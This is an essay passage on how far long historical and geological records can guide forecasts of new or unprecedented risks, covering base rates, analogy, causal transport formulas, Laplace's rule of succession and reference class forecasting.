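# When the Distant Past Is a Good Guide to a New Risk

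## What does it mean to judge a new risk by the distant past?

Some dangers have never struck, or not within living memory. To judge them, people often turn to very long records of ancient climates, mass extinctions, centuries of epidemics, the arrival of earlier technologies, or the survival of the human species. A precedent is a past case, or a series of past cases, that someone offers as evidence about a future one. The trouble with precedents from the distant past is that although a longer record holds more evidence, more has also changed since it began.

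People debating climate change often argue that warming cannot end us because the Earth has been much hotter than it is now and life survived. Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) makes a similar but more careful claim, that global temperatures have several times been more than 17 °C higher without setting off runaway feedbacks that killed all life. That ancient heat is good evidence against one specific fear, that heating past some threshold would feed on itself until the planet became uninhabitable.

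The popular version draws a much larger conclusion from the same facts. "Life survived" would be true even if the planet had lost nearly all its large animals, but "us" means people, and probably farms and cities too. The record is also less comforting than the slogan. Halstead notes that climate change did coincide with ecological disaster before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, and Quanta Magazine's *A Biography of Earth Across the Age of Animals* (2025) describes the greenhouse climate of 250 million years ago as "near-fatal".

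The popular argument needs evidence that whatever protected life then also protects people now, and that fast heating does no more harm than slow heating did. Past temperatures alone don't establish either claim. The sentence about ancient heat can also stand for four different arguments, so anyone checking it first needs to know which one is meant.

### Four arguments from one record

Judging a new risk by the distant past might mean counting past hot periods and using the fraction that were catastrophic as the chance that this one will be. That fraction is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a stated class of cases, called the reference class. Insurers use base rates for house fires and car crashes, for which they have plenty of claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, describes two situations in which they cannot: the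 risk is so new that few losses exist, or losses exist but are a poor guide to future ones. Waiting for more claims fixes a shortage of data, but it does not help if conditions have changed since the old claims. Waiting is also unsafe if the first claim might ruin the insurer, which is why, according to the paper, novel catastrophic risks typically drive insurers out of the market.

Another argument might be that life has come through everything so far. This is a survival record, a period in which the disaster in question never happened. People often treat it as a base rate with zero events in the numerator, but it differs from an ordinary base rate in two ways. It contains no instance of the disaster, so nobody can study how one would unfold. And some disasters would have left nobody to do the counting. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only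 some histories could have left anyone to observe them. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) work out how much 200,000 years of human survival can prove despite this bias, but only for natural dangers that our ancestors also faced.

Someone else might reason by analogy from a single episode, expecting what happened then to happen again. One such episode is the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), a natural warming of about 5 °C some 56 million years ago. In an analogy, the known case is the source, the case to forecast is the target, and applying a conclusion from the source to the target is transfer. A single case has no frequency, so the strength of an analogy depends entirely on how closely the two cases resemble each other in the respects that matter. A longer record does not strengthen the analogy, and one important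 difference between the cases can invalidate it.

The careful version of the heat argument uses the past in another way, to test a mechanism, the chain of causes that produces an outcome. In theory, enough warming sets off feedbacks which then run away. If so, the hottest periods of the past should have run away too, and they did not. This kind of test can apply to situations unlike any in the record, because it supports a conclusion about causes, which can hold even if past outcomes don't repeat. The result is narrow, since evidence against runaway heating does not change the risk of failed harvests or flooded cities.

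People who confuse these arguments end up defending one with evidence for another. For example, the objection that the PETM warming was far slower than today's weakens the analogy, but it doesn't affect the test of the runaway theory unless the feedbacks depend on the speed of warming. It is also a mistake to count the four arguments as independent evidence, because they may all rely on the same few rock cores, and an error in dating those cores would undermine all four.

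### What "new" can mean

How much the distant past helps depends on what is new about the risk, and people use "new" to describe several situations that have little in common.

A risk can have a new cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might kill everyone, gives the example of nuclear bombs, which the science of the last century made possible. No tally of wars before 1945 includes an exchange of nuclear weapons, and fewer than a hundred of humanity's 200,000 years of survival were spent with such weapons. A new cause therefore leaves us without a base rate and makes most of the survival record irrelevant, but what we know about mechanisms can still apply, because blast, fire and smoke follow the same physics whatever starts them.

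A risk can also have a familiar cause but a new size or speed. LoBianco (2025) describes how Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who teach crisis leadership at Harvard Kennedy School, classify the emergencies that planners fail to anticipate, and extreme scale is one of their categories. American agencies fight thousands of wildland fires every year and are well prepared for them, but the Los Angeles fires of early 2025 required far more people and equipment than anyone had planned for. A planner in this position has records of many events but is asking about one more extreme than any of them. The count of ordinary fires is useful evidence only if there is some reason to think that large fires behave like small ones.

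Sometimes a hazard has not changed but the population exposed to it has. Large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts have always threatened people, yet Mani, Erwin and Johnson write in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks from them have grown. A geologist's count of eruptions per thousand years may be as reliable as ever, but a count of deaths per eruption from centuries when few people lived near the volcano is almost useless for estimating deaths today.

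Finally, old parts can combine in a new way. Howitt and Leonard's example is Japan in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami led to the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. Such combinations are easy to underestimate because each part has a reassuring base rate. Suppose each of two failures happens one year in a hundred. If they are unconnected, both will happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the first always sets off the second, both will happen about once in a hundred years. The separate records of the two failures look the same in either case, so estimating the joint risk requires knowing whether one failure causes the other.

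Howitt and Leonard also have a category for wholly unprecedented events, and they put COVID-19 in it. That choice is more debatable, because the virus was new but pandemics of respiratory disease were not. Whether COVID-19 had a precedent depends on how one describes it. Their account of what went wrong is still useful. People at first relied on the wrong precedent, taking the disease for a more familiar kind of outbreak, and the mistake helped it spread.

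### Why a perfect record can mislead

The practical difficulty rests on an old philosophical one. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), granted that experience informs us about the objects we have examined and the period in which we examined them, but asked "why this experience should be extended to future times, and to other objects". Bread has nourished us until now, but what shows that the next loaf, which merely looks the same, will too? Logic cannot show it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes; we can imagine trees that flourish in December and wither in June. Experience cannot show it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one here would be circular.

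Hume wrote that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, but he argued that our trust in it does not rest on reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* lists later replies, including Peter Strawson's view that the whole problem is a conceptual misunderstanding and Karl Popper's outright rejection of induction. A forecaster can leave that dispute open because Hume's doubt applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and next century's epidemics. To trust precedent in one case and distrust it in the other, a forecaster needs a more specific reason.

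Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912) describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken naturally expected to be fed again, and Russell comments that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have served it better. For example, the rule that unsupported bodies fall has exceptions, such as balloons and aeroplanes. The laws of motion and gravitation have no such exceptions, and they explain why a balloon rises as well as why a stone falls. Similarly, a collision with a large body could stop the Earth's rotation and prevent tomorrow's sunrise without breaking the laws of motion. The daily feeding was a fragile regularity because it depended on the man's purpose in keeping the chicken, which was also his reason for killing it.

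Russell was fairer to the chicken than people who retell the story, who tend to make it a fool. He argued that probability is always relative to the data one has, so somebody who has seen a great many white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, and a black swan does not prove the reasoning bad. But a person who also knows that colour varies a great deal within many animal species should be less confident. A forecast from precedent can thus be reasonable and still wrong. Information about why the regularity has held improves the forecast, and more repetitions do not provide that information. We also cannot defend forecasts from the past by replying that they have usually come true, because that, as Russell says, is experience of "past futures", and the question is about future ones.

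### Constant laws and constant rates

Geologists faced the same question, because nobody had watched the rocks form. In *Theory of the Earth* (1788), Hutton proposed to reason from present processes to past events, and from past events to future ones, "upon the supposition that the operations of nature are equable and steady". He argued that because water carries soil to the sea today, it must, given enough time, have worn down whole continents, and it will wear down ours. Charles Lyell took the same approach in his *Principles of Geology* (first volume 1830), and in 1832 the scholar William Whewell named Lyell's school the "Uniformitarians".

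The word "steady" covers two claims, and much later confusion comes from treating them as one. Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, an essay on the history of the idea, recounts how the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould separated them in 1965. What Gould called methodological uniformitarianism is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Substantive uniformitarianism is the theory that rates or material conditions have stayed the same. No one could reconstruct the past without constant laws, whereas the claim that rates are constant is an ordinary hypothesis that evidence can refute.

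Dresow shows that Lyell's contemporaries had already noticed the gap, so Gould was wrong to suggest later that Lyell had introduced constant rates without their noticing. The geologist Roderick Murchison accepted constant laws but insisted that causes had at times acted with far greater intensity than humans had ever witnessed. Adam Sedgwick complained in 1831 that Lyell's theory assumed nature had never brought elements together in ways we have not seen, which is the problem of new combinations. In 1869 the biologist T. H. Huxley gave the example of a clock that runs with perfect regularity, but whose hammer could be set to explode a barrel of gunpowder at intervals that look lawless to anyone who watches only the pendulum.

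People arguing about new risks confuse the two claims in both directions. The laws of physics have not changed, but this does not show that disasters will be as rare as before. Even if rates, populations and machines are all different now, the same laws hold, so a mechanism that someone has tested against the past can still apply. The term "uniformitarianism" is not much help in distinguishing the claims. Romano (2015), in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*, lists eleven qualified versions of it, from "behavioural" to "taxonomic".

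### A small calculation

Statisticians use the term stationarity for Gould's constant rates. It is the assumption that the process producing the events has not changed over time. The constant quantity is often a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Learning about a hazard rate from a record requires likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayesian updating gives each rival hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by the hypothesis's likelihood, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

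Suppose a disaster has not happened in 100 years of records, and that before looking at those records we thought its hazard rate was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 a year. If the hazard rate is a constant μ, the chance of getting through *t* years without the event is e^(−μ*t*), the formula Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to the survival of humanity. A century without the disaster therefore had a probability of e^(−1), or 0.37, under the higher rate and e^(−0.1), or 0.90, under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.90), or 29%. The quiet century is fairly modest evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance of disaster in the coming year, averaged over the two hypotheses, from 0.55% to 0.36%.

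A quiet century is evidence only because it is more probable under one of the two hypotheses than under the other. Compare a chicken that is fed every day. A farmer who plans to eat the chicken feeds it daily, and so does a farmer who keeps it for its eggs. The feedings are equally likely in either case, so no number of them can show which kind of farmer the chicken has.

Suppose instead that the hazard rate is not stationary. Something changed ten years ago, and the old rate carries no information about the new one. Only the last ten of the hundred years are then relevant to the present danger. Ten quiet years had a probability of 0.90 under the higher rate and 0.99 under the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48%. The hundred-year record has lost almost all its value as evidence about the present danger.

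Nuclear war is a real case of the same kind. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) models it with a hazard rate that varies over time, and estimates an annual hazard of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for states that keep their weapons on high alert, the same range as in the example. The paper finds that the hazard appears to have dropped substantially since the Cold War, but the few years since then provide only weak evidence of how high it is today.

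## What makes one case a good guide to another?

A forecaster needs some way to tell which differences between a precedent and a new case matter. Conditions always change somewhat, so if every difference disqualified a precedent, nobody could learn from the past. But some differences do matter, as in the last example, where the hundred quiet years were no longer good evidence once the hazard had changed.

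Counting resemblances is the obvious method, but its result depends mostly on which resemblances are relevant. John Stuart Mill defended a version in which every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats the philosopher Peter Achinstein's example of a perfect match that is irrelevant. "Has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that lines of one length do, because the shared rules have no bearing on grouping.

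### Similarities and causes

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows whether the two cases are alike in some respect, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. The vertical relations, within each column, are the connections between the properties of a single case, above all which of them cause which.

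The rows fall into three groups, which Hesse described using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about the source but have not been able to check in the target.

Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets shows how the table works. Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and take their light from it, as the Earth does, that they turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have living creatures too. If we take Mars as the target, the orbit, sunlight, rotation and moons are all positive analogy. Seas were neutral for Reid, who could not check for them, but we now know that Mars has none, so they belong to the negative analogy. The argument looks respectable horizontally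 but is very weak vertically, because Reid had no account of how spinning or having a moon helps to produce life on Earth, and more shared properties of that kind would not have improved it.

Hesse therefore required the vertical relations in the source to be causal, and she rejected an analogy when the target turned out to lack something essential to those causes. For example, physicists had some success treating heat as a fluid until they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to how fluids flow, so Hesse rejected the analogy.

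The causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together in the laboratory, but his prediction was still a good guess. Franklin could also test it ("Let the experiment be made"). People forecasting catastrophes usually can't test their predictions, which is a reason to hold them to a standard closer to Hesse's than to Franklin's.

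Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and a full theory of analogy, keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but allows some that are not causal. On his account, someone who offers a precedent must state the prior association, which is the exact connection within the source between the features the two cases share and the outcome to be transferred. They must also show that the same connection could hold in the target. The analogy fails if there is a critical difference, meaning that the target lacks something the connection depends on.

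We can't tell which differences are critical until we have stated the connection. For example, the slower pace of the PETM warming is critical to a claim about whether species can migrate in time, but it may be irrelevant to a claim about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide eventually causes.

A resemblance between two cases can even count against a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Ancient Mars is the better candidate for life even though it resembled Antarctica less, because cold is an obstacle that the Antarctic microbes have to overcome.

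Bartha's test establishes that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, but a forecaster usually wants more than that. An analogy can pass the test while we still don't know whether the two cases share most of the features in the table, because an undiscovered difference can't count against it. This is often the situation with new risks, so the lack of a known critical difference is very weak support for an analogy until someone has searched thoroughly for one, after which it is fairly strong.

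### Rules or local facts

John Norton thinks the search for general tests of analogy is a mistake. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* argues that Hesse's and Bartha's refinements always leave some step to intuition, and that further refinements will never eliminate this reliance. On this view, a local fact that covers both cases, which Norton calls the fact of analogy, justifies an inference from one to the other.

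Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points on the moon appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow, and merge with it, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the dawn before the plains do. He inferred that the moon has mountains and calculated that the tallest were about four miles high. The inference was justified because the moving dark patches were shadows, cast by light travelling in straight lines. Given that fact, he didn't need the comparison with Earth. As Norton points out, he could equally have mentioned a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room, whose nose catches the light first.

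The moon also has large depressions that look like seas, but they hold no water. Both inferences were drawn from the Earth to the moon, so measuring how much the two resemble each other overall could not have shown which inference was good.

If Norton is right, the way to improve an analogy is to measure something. Engineers who use the Reynolds analogy assume that a fluid flowing through a tube loses heat to the walls by the same process by which it loses momentum to friction. The analogy is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested it by measuring both losses, rather than by debating how alike heat and momentum are. They found that the predicted proportion holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids, and for any fluid in smooth flow.

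Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal schema exists but objects that the fact of analogy is often the end-point of the inference rather than its basis. This objection is serious for new risks, because people are usually arguing about whether a past epidemic and a future one would follow the same course for the same reasons. If we already knew that they would, we would hardly need the analogy. Norton seems right about what makes a transfer succeed, but Bartha is more helpful beforehand, because once we have clearly stated the prior association, we know which fact to look for.

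### The extrapolator's circle

Looking for that fact in the target leads to a problem that Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. We study a source because we cannot study the target directly. To know that the source is a good guide, we have to know that the same causes operate in both. But if we knew which causes operate in the target, we could forecast from them without the source.

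One way out, which Steel calls simple induction, is to transfer conclusions from one case to the other unless there is some reason not to. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, notes that the less we know about the two cases, the fewer reasons we have to hold back, so ignorance perversely makes the inference look better.

Steel himself replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it concerns the right part. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in the source step by step, then compares the source and target only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. If the effects of several steps must all pass through a later one, comparing that later step covers them all.

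Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats, though researchers did not find that it does so in mice. Researchers could not ethically test the poison on people, and surveys of people who had eaten it were hard to interpret because many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. So researchers compared how the three species metabolise aflatoxin. The early stage is similar in all three, but at a later stage mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat is the better guide to humans without tracing every step from the poison to a human tumour. Overall resemblance would not have helped them choose between the two animals, because rats and mice look far more like each other than either looks like us.

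This is close to what Bartha asks for. The mechanism serves as the prior association, and the comparison focuses on critical differences. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) likewise finds Bartha's and Steel's approaches "not different in spirit", though Steel's is more detailed.

Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* why new risks are harder to assess than aflatoxin. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. With a new risk, we have to predict what a cause will do in a place where it has never operated. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and we want to know whether they would do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and some people elsewhere have used them for fishing. We can't learn from the new region's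 statistics whether people there will hang the nets or fish with them, because nobody there has had one yet.

A disaster that has never happened leaves us in the same position. Khosrowi's suggestions are modest, but they apply here too. We can test the parts of the mechanism that already exist, for instance whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. We can also ask people who know the place what they and their neighbours would do with a net. Khosrowi grants that such reports are often unreliable and won't give an exact number.

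The new thing may also change the mechanism we compared. Steel describes an irrigation project, studied by the anthropologist James Scott, that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first most villagers did better. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to replant, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. That cut the neighbours' wages and undermined the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to secure their labour. An economist who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have been wrong about it afterwards.

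### Reweighting known conditions

Sometimes we know how the source and the target differ and can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a correction is legitimate. The simplest case gives what they call a transport formula:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z)

Suppose y is death and x is infection with some disease. P stands for probabilities in the source population and P\* for probabilities in the target. The vertical bar means "given". z stands for a condition that affects the outcome and is more common in one population than in the other, here age group. So P(y|do(x),z) is the chance that an infected person in age group z dies, as measured in the source, and P\*(z) is the share of the target population in that age group. We multiply the two for each age group, and Σ means that we add up the results.

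The notation do(x) means that we imagine setting x ourselves, as an experimenter would, instead of observing who happens to get infected. People who catch a disease may be frailer than those who escape it, which would distort the comparison. The left-hand side is therefore the chance of death in the target if infection struck people regardless of who they were.

Suppose a disease kills 0.1% of the young and 5% of the old. In a source population where 10% of people are old, overall fatality is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. In a target population where 30% are old, it is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%. The disease is the same in both, but someone who applied the 0.59% rate to the target population would fail to predict more than 60% of the deaths.

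Demographers have done this kind of arithmetic for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of when it works, and their warning about stand-ins for the real cause is especially useful. Their example uses language skill as a stand-in for age, but the same problem could arise with our disease. Suppose the source records mention only whether patients wore glasses, and that in the source all the old wore them and none of the young did. The records would show 5% of glasses-wearers dying and 0.1% of everyone else. If 30% of people in the target wear glasses and we treat glasses as z, the formula gives 1.57%. That is correct if 30% of the target is old. But if only 10% are old, and the other glasses-wearers are young people who read a lot, the right answer is 0.59%. The records are identical in both situations, so we can choose the right answer only if we know why more people wear glasses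 in the target.

Pearl and Bareinboim put that knowledge into a causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might work differently in the target. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both populations. If every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and the diagram at least makes the assumptions explicit.

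The transport formula fits Norton's view rather well, even though it may look like the sort of general rule he says does not exist. It gives the right answer only where the risk at each age is the same in both populations, which is a local fact that the formula does not establish.

Khosrowi points to another form of the same weakness. Reweighting corrects only for a different mix of ages, but age can also matter more in one population than in the other, or the disease can kill by a different route. If a new strain kills 5% of the young as well as 5% of the old, fatality is 5% whatever the age structure. We could measure the risk at each age in the target population, but then we would no longer need the source, and we are back in the extrapolator's circle. A partial comparison of the kind Steel recommends, perhaps of how the two strains behave in cells from young donors, could support the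 assumption that the risk at each age is the same in both populations, without our having to measure it directly in the target.

### Conditions that never occurred in the source

The formula needs a number from the source for every condition found in the target. If a condition never occurred in the source, that number does not exist, and reweighting cannot supply it. Suppose the target population is 65% young, 30% old, and 5% people of any age who take drugs that suppress the immune system. Suppose also that the source records predate such drugs. The young and the old contribute 0.65 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 1.6%, but the people taking the drugs contribute 0.05 times a rate that the source records cannot provide.

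Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that conditions in the target also occur in the source population. Collecting more data will eventually capture a condition that is rare in the source, but not one that is absent from it. When a condition is absent, according to *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026), the data no longer determine the average effect in the target, and researchers have to change the question. This problem is separate from whether the mechanism is the same. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the causal diagram determines which mechanisms can transfer, while the source data determine whether researchers can evaluate a particular formula.

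Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested the available responses on a case where they knew the answer. A trial had compared two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and the other offering walk-in testing. The researchers removed the women from the data, leaving 1,016 men, and tried to predict the benefit of the kits at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Using the result for men alone and leaving gender out of the adjustment both overestimated the benefit, because the kits had worked better for men. When the researchers added an outside model of how women differ, the estimate was almost exactly right if the model was accurate, though with a wider margin of error, and too high if the model was wrong. The accurate model came from the data they had removed, so the experiment shows that good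 outside knowledge would solve the problem, but it does not show that we will usually have such knowledge.

Zivich and colleagues also observe that ignoring the missing group is less cautious than it seems. Letting men stand in for women amounts to assuming that the difference between them is exactly zero. A forecaster who leaves an unprecedented condition out of the calculation makes the same kind of assumption, usually without defending it.

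We can report a range without using a model. Fatality in our target is about 1.6% if none of the people on immune-suppressing drugs would die, and about 6.6% if all of them would. The upper figure is four times the lower, even though only one person in twenty falls outside the old records. Knowing the mechanism narrows the range. For example, if we are confident that these patients would fare no better than old people, the lower figure rises to about 1.8%.

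For conditions that vary by degree, such as a dose or a temperature, researchers can assume that outcomes do not change too abruptly. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) assumes a limit on how much the average outcome can vary outside the data, which gives a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose each extra degree of heat can change crop losses by at most two percentage points. At three degrees above the hottest year on record, losses must then be within six points of that year's figure. The range widens the further we extrapolate, and a no-analogue climate may require us to extrapolate a long way. But the two-point limit is an assumption about temperatures nobody has recorded. If crops fail suddenly one degree above the record, the threshold may not be detectable in past harvests, and forecasters would have to learn about it from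 plant biology.

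## Which past cases should be counted, and how accurate are forecasts based on them?

Comparing mechanisms step by step takes knowledge that forecasters often lack, so many count past cases instead. The base rate they get depends on which cases they treat as alike. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both could be true. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, then has a 90% chance of being harmed by moving there if we count English people, but a 90% chance of being helped if we count people with tuberculosis.

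Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help if anyone had collected them. But Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and each would divide the class again. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, and advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This can work for a life insurer with millions of customers. But for an event that has never happened, the narrowest class is empty, and the forecaster has to decide how far to widen it.

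Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. A theory that treats probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then it gives a forecaster no guidance. If it requires beliefs to follow the evidence, it has to specify which evidence. Hájek concludes that the basic kind of probability is conditional, so a figure such as "3%" is incomplete until we add what it is conditional on.

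The problem of choosing which past cases to count is easier when there are many forecasts. A bank that predicts defaults for thousands of borrowers can check which ways of grouping them predicted best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem for many predictions made together but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what a new catastrophic risk usually is.

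### The rule of succession

Even a forecaster who has settled on a class may find no disasters in it. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a risk of zero, which nobody should believe after a handful of cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula that avoids this. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

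The formula follows from Bayesian updating if, before seeing any cases, we consider every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a disaster and one without.

Suppose engineers want to estimate the chance that a new kind of fuel plant will have a catastrophic explosion. If they count 50 earlier kinds of industrial plant, none of which had one, the rule gives 1/52, or 1.9%. If they count only the three kinds that stored a similar gas, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. The second estimate is about ten times the first, although neither group had an explosion. These numbers are invented, but people also disagree about which cases to count when they estimate real risks.

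The 20% comes mostly from the starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and three quiet cases lower that only to 20%. Another common starting assumption, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives 12.5% for the small class and about 1% for the large one. When the record is short, the way we divide it also matters. After three quiet centuries, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of disaster in the next century, but 25% if we count the same record as 300 quiet years.

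A high figure from a small class mainly reflects ignorance, and reporting it as evidence of danger would be a mistake. The low figure is no better founded, since it relies on 47 kinds of plant that never stored the gas. The engineers could compromise by counting each of those 47 as a tenth of a case, which gives 1/9.7, or about 10%. But they would have to base the nine-tenths discount on knowledge of how such plants explode, not on the count.

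Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) applied the rule to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. People ridiculed Laplace for this, but he meant the rule for people who know only the count. In the next sentence, he wrote that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

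### When counting beats planning

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave reasons to think that even people who know a case well need to count similar past cases. In the 1970s Kahneman was part of a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members privately estimated how long the work would take, and all the estimates were between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who was an expert on curricula how long similar teams had taken. The colleague, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the others', recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

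Kahneman later called the team's original approach, which relied on the details of its own case, the inside view. The team had ignored what he called the outside view, which bases a forecast on the record of similar cases. The details misled the team because its members could imagine the steps of their plan but not the many things that might interrupt it. The expert already knew the record of similar cases but had not thought to use it.

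In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way to combine the two. Start from the average of the class, and move toward your own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate in the past:

forecast = average + *r* × (own estimate − average),

where *r* is the correlation between people's estimates and the outcomes. If similar projects average eight years, you expect two, and *r* is 0.2, the forecast is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8), or 6.8 years. The formula needs a record of past estimates as well as past outcomes, so for an unprecedented danger nobody can measure *r*.

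*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg turned these figures into a procedure called reference class forecasting. An official picks a class of completed projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. British guidance from 2004 set the addition for rail projects at 40% if the official would accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% for a one-in-five chance. The method was used early on for a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. The promoters' own estimate, including contingencies,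 was £320 million, while adding 57% to the base estimate gave £400 million. The city eventually built a shortened combination of this line and another for about £776 million. Because the plan changed, the final cost is a poor test of the forecast, but it gives little reason to think £400 million was too high.

Conditions for the outside view are about as good here as they get, because there were hundreds of finished projects with known final costs and the bias had stayed steady for decades. The choice of class still mattered, since applying the average for roads to a railway would have left out more than half of the usual overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought that promoters often lowered their estimates deliberately to win approval. Promoters who expect officials to add 57% could lower them further, which would make the correction too small.

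### Rival classes

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the way people extend these results to unfamiliar events. Yudkowsky points out in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that the supporting experiments concern things like students finishing assignments, where the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. When the new case is less similar, each side can choose a class that gives the answer it already favours, then refuse to discuss details by calling them the inside view. People have since called this "reference class tennis". In the fuel plant example, one engineer might compare the plant with 50 kinds of industrial plant, and another with the three that stored similar gas. A third could choose ammunition depots, some of which have exploded, and the exchange could go on indefinitely.

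This problem has partial remedies. We can ask anyone who proposes a class to show Bartha's prior association, the link between the features its cases share and the outcome. Ammunition depots belong in the class if the new gas can detonate in storage, and chemists can test that. Where many outcomes are known, we can also check which class would have predicted past cases better, as we can with the transport figures for rail and road. If several classes are still defensible, the forecaster can report the whole range. The engineers' range would run from 1.9% to 20% or higher, which is very wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting either end alone.

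An engineer who forecasts from the details of the plant still has to choose classes of valves and operators to judge how often its valves fail and how often operators ignore alarms. These classes are often much better than "new kinds of plant" because they contain thousands of cases. I think the most useful lesson from Yudkowsky's complaint is that breaking a new risk into familiar parts can replace one unanswerable question about classes with several ordinary ones, provided that the parts cover the risk.

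In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also works on AI, observes that people now use "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes, including extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, averaging opinions or distrusting strange conclusions. The evidence for reference classes does not automatically support all of these, so Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method.

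This advice is easy to follow and prevents confusion. For example, people use "the outside view" to mean both "things will stay as they are" and "the trend will continue", which give conflicting forecasts for anything that has been growing quickly. But Kokotajlo's argument is only about the label, so it does not weaken the case for counting similar events.

### How leaders choose their precedents

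Governments facing a crisis seldom count past cases and more often rely on somebody's memory of an earlier crisis. The historian Ernest May concluded in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers ordinarily used history badly. They tended to use the first parallel that came to mind, without looking for others or asking how it differed from the present.

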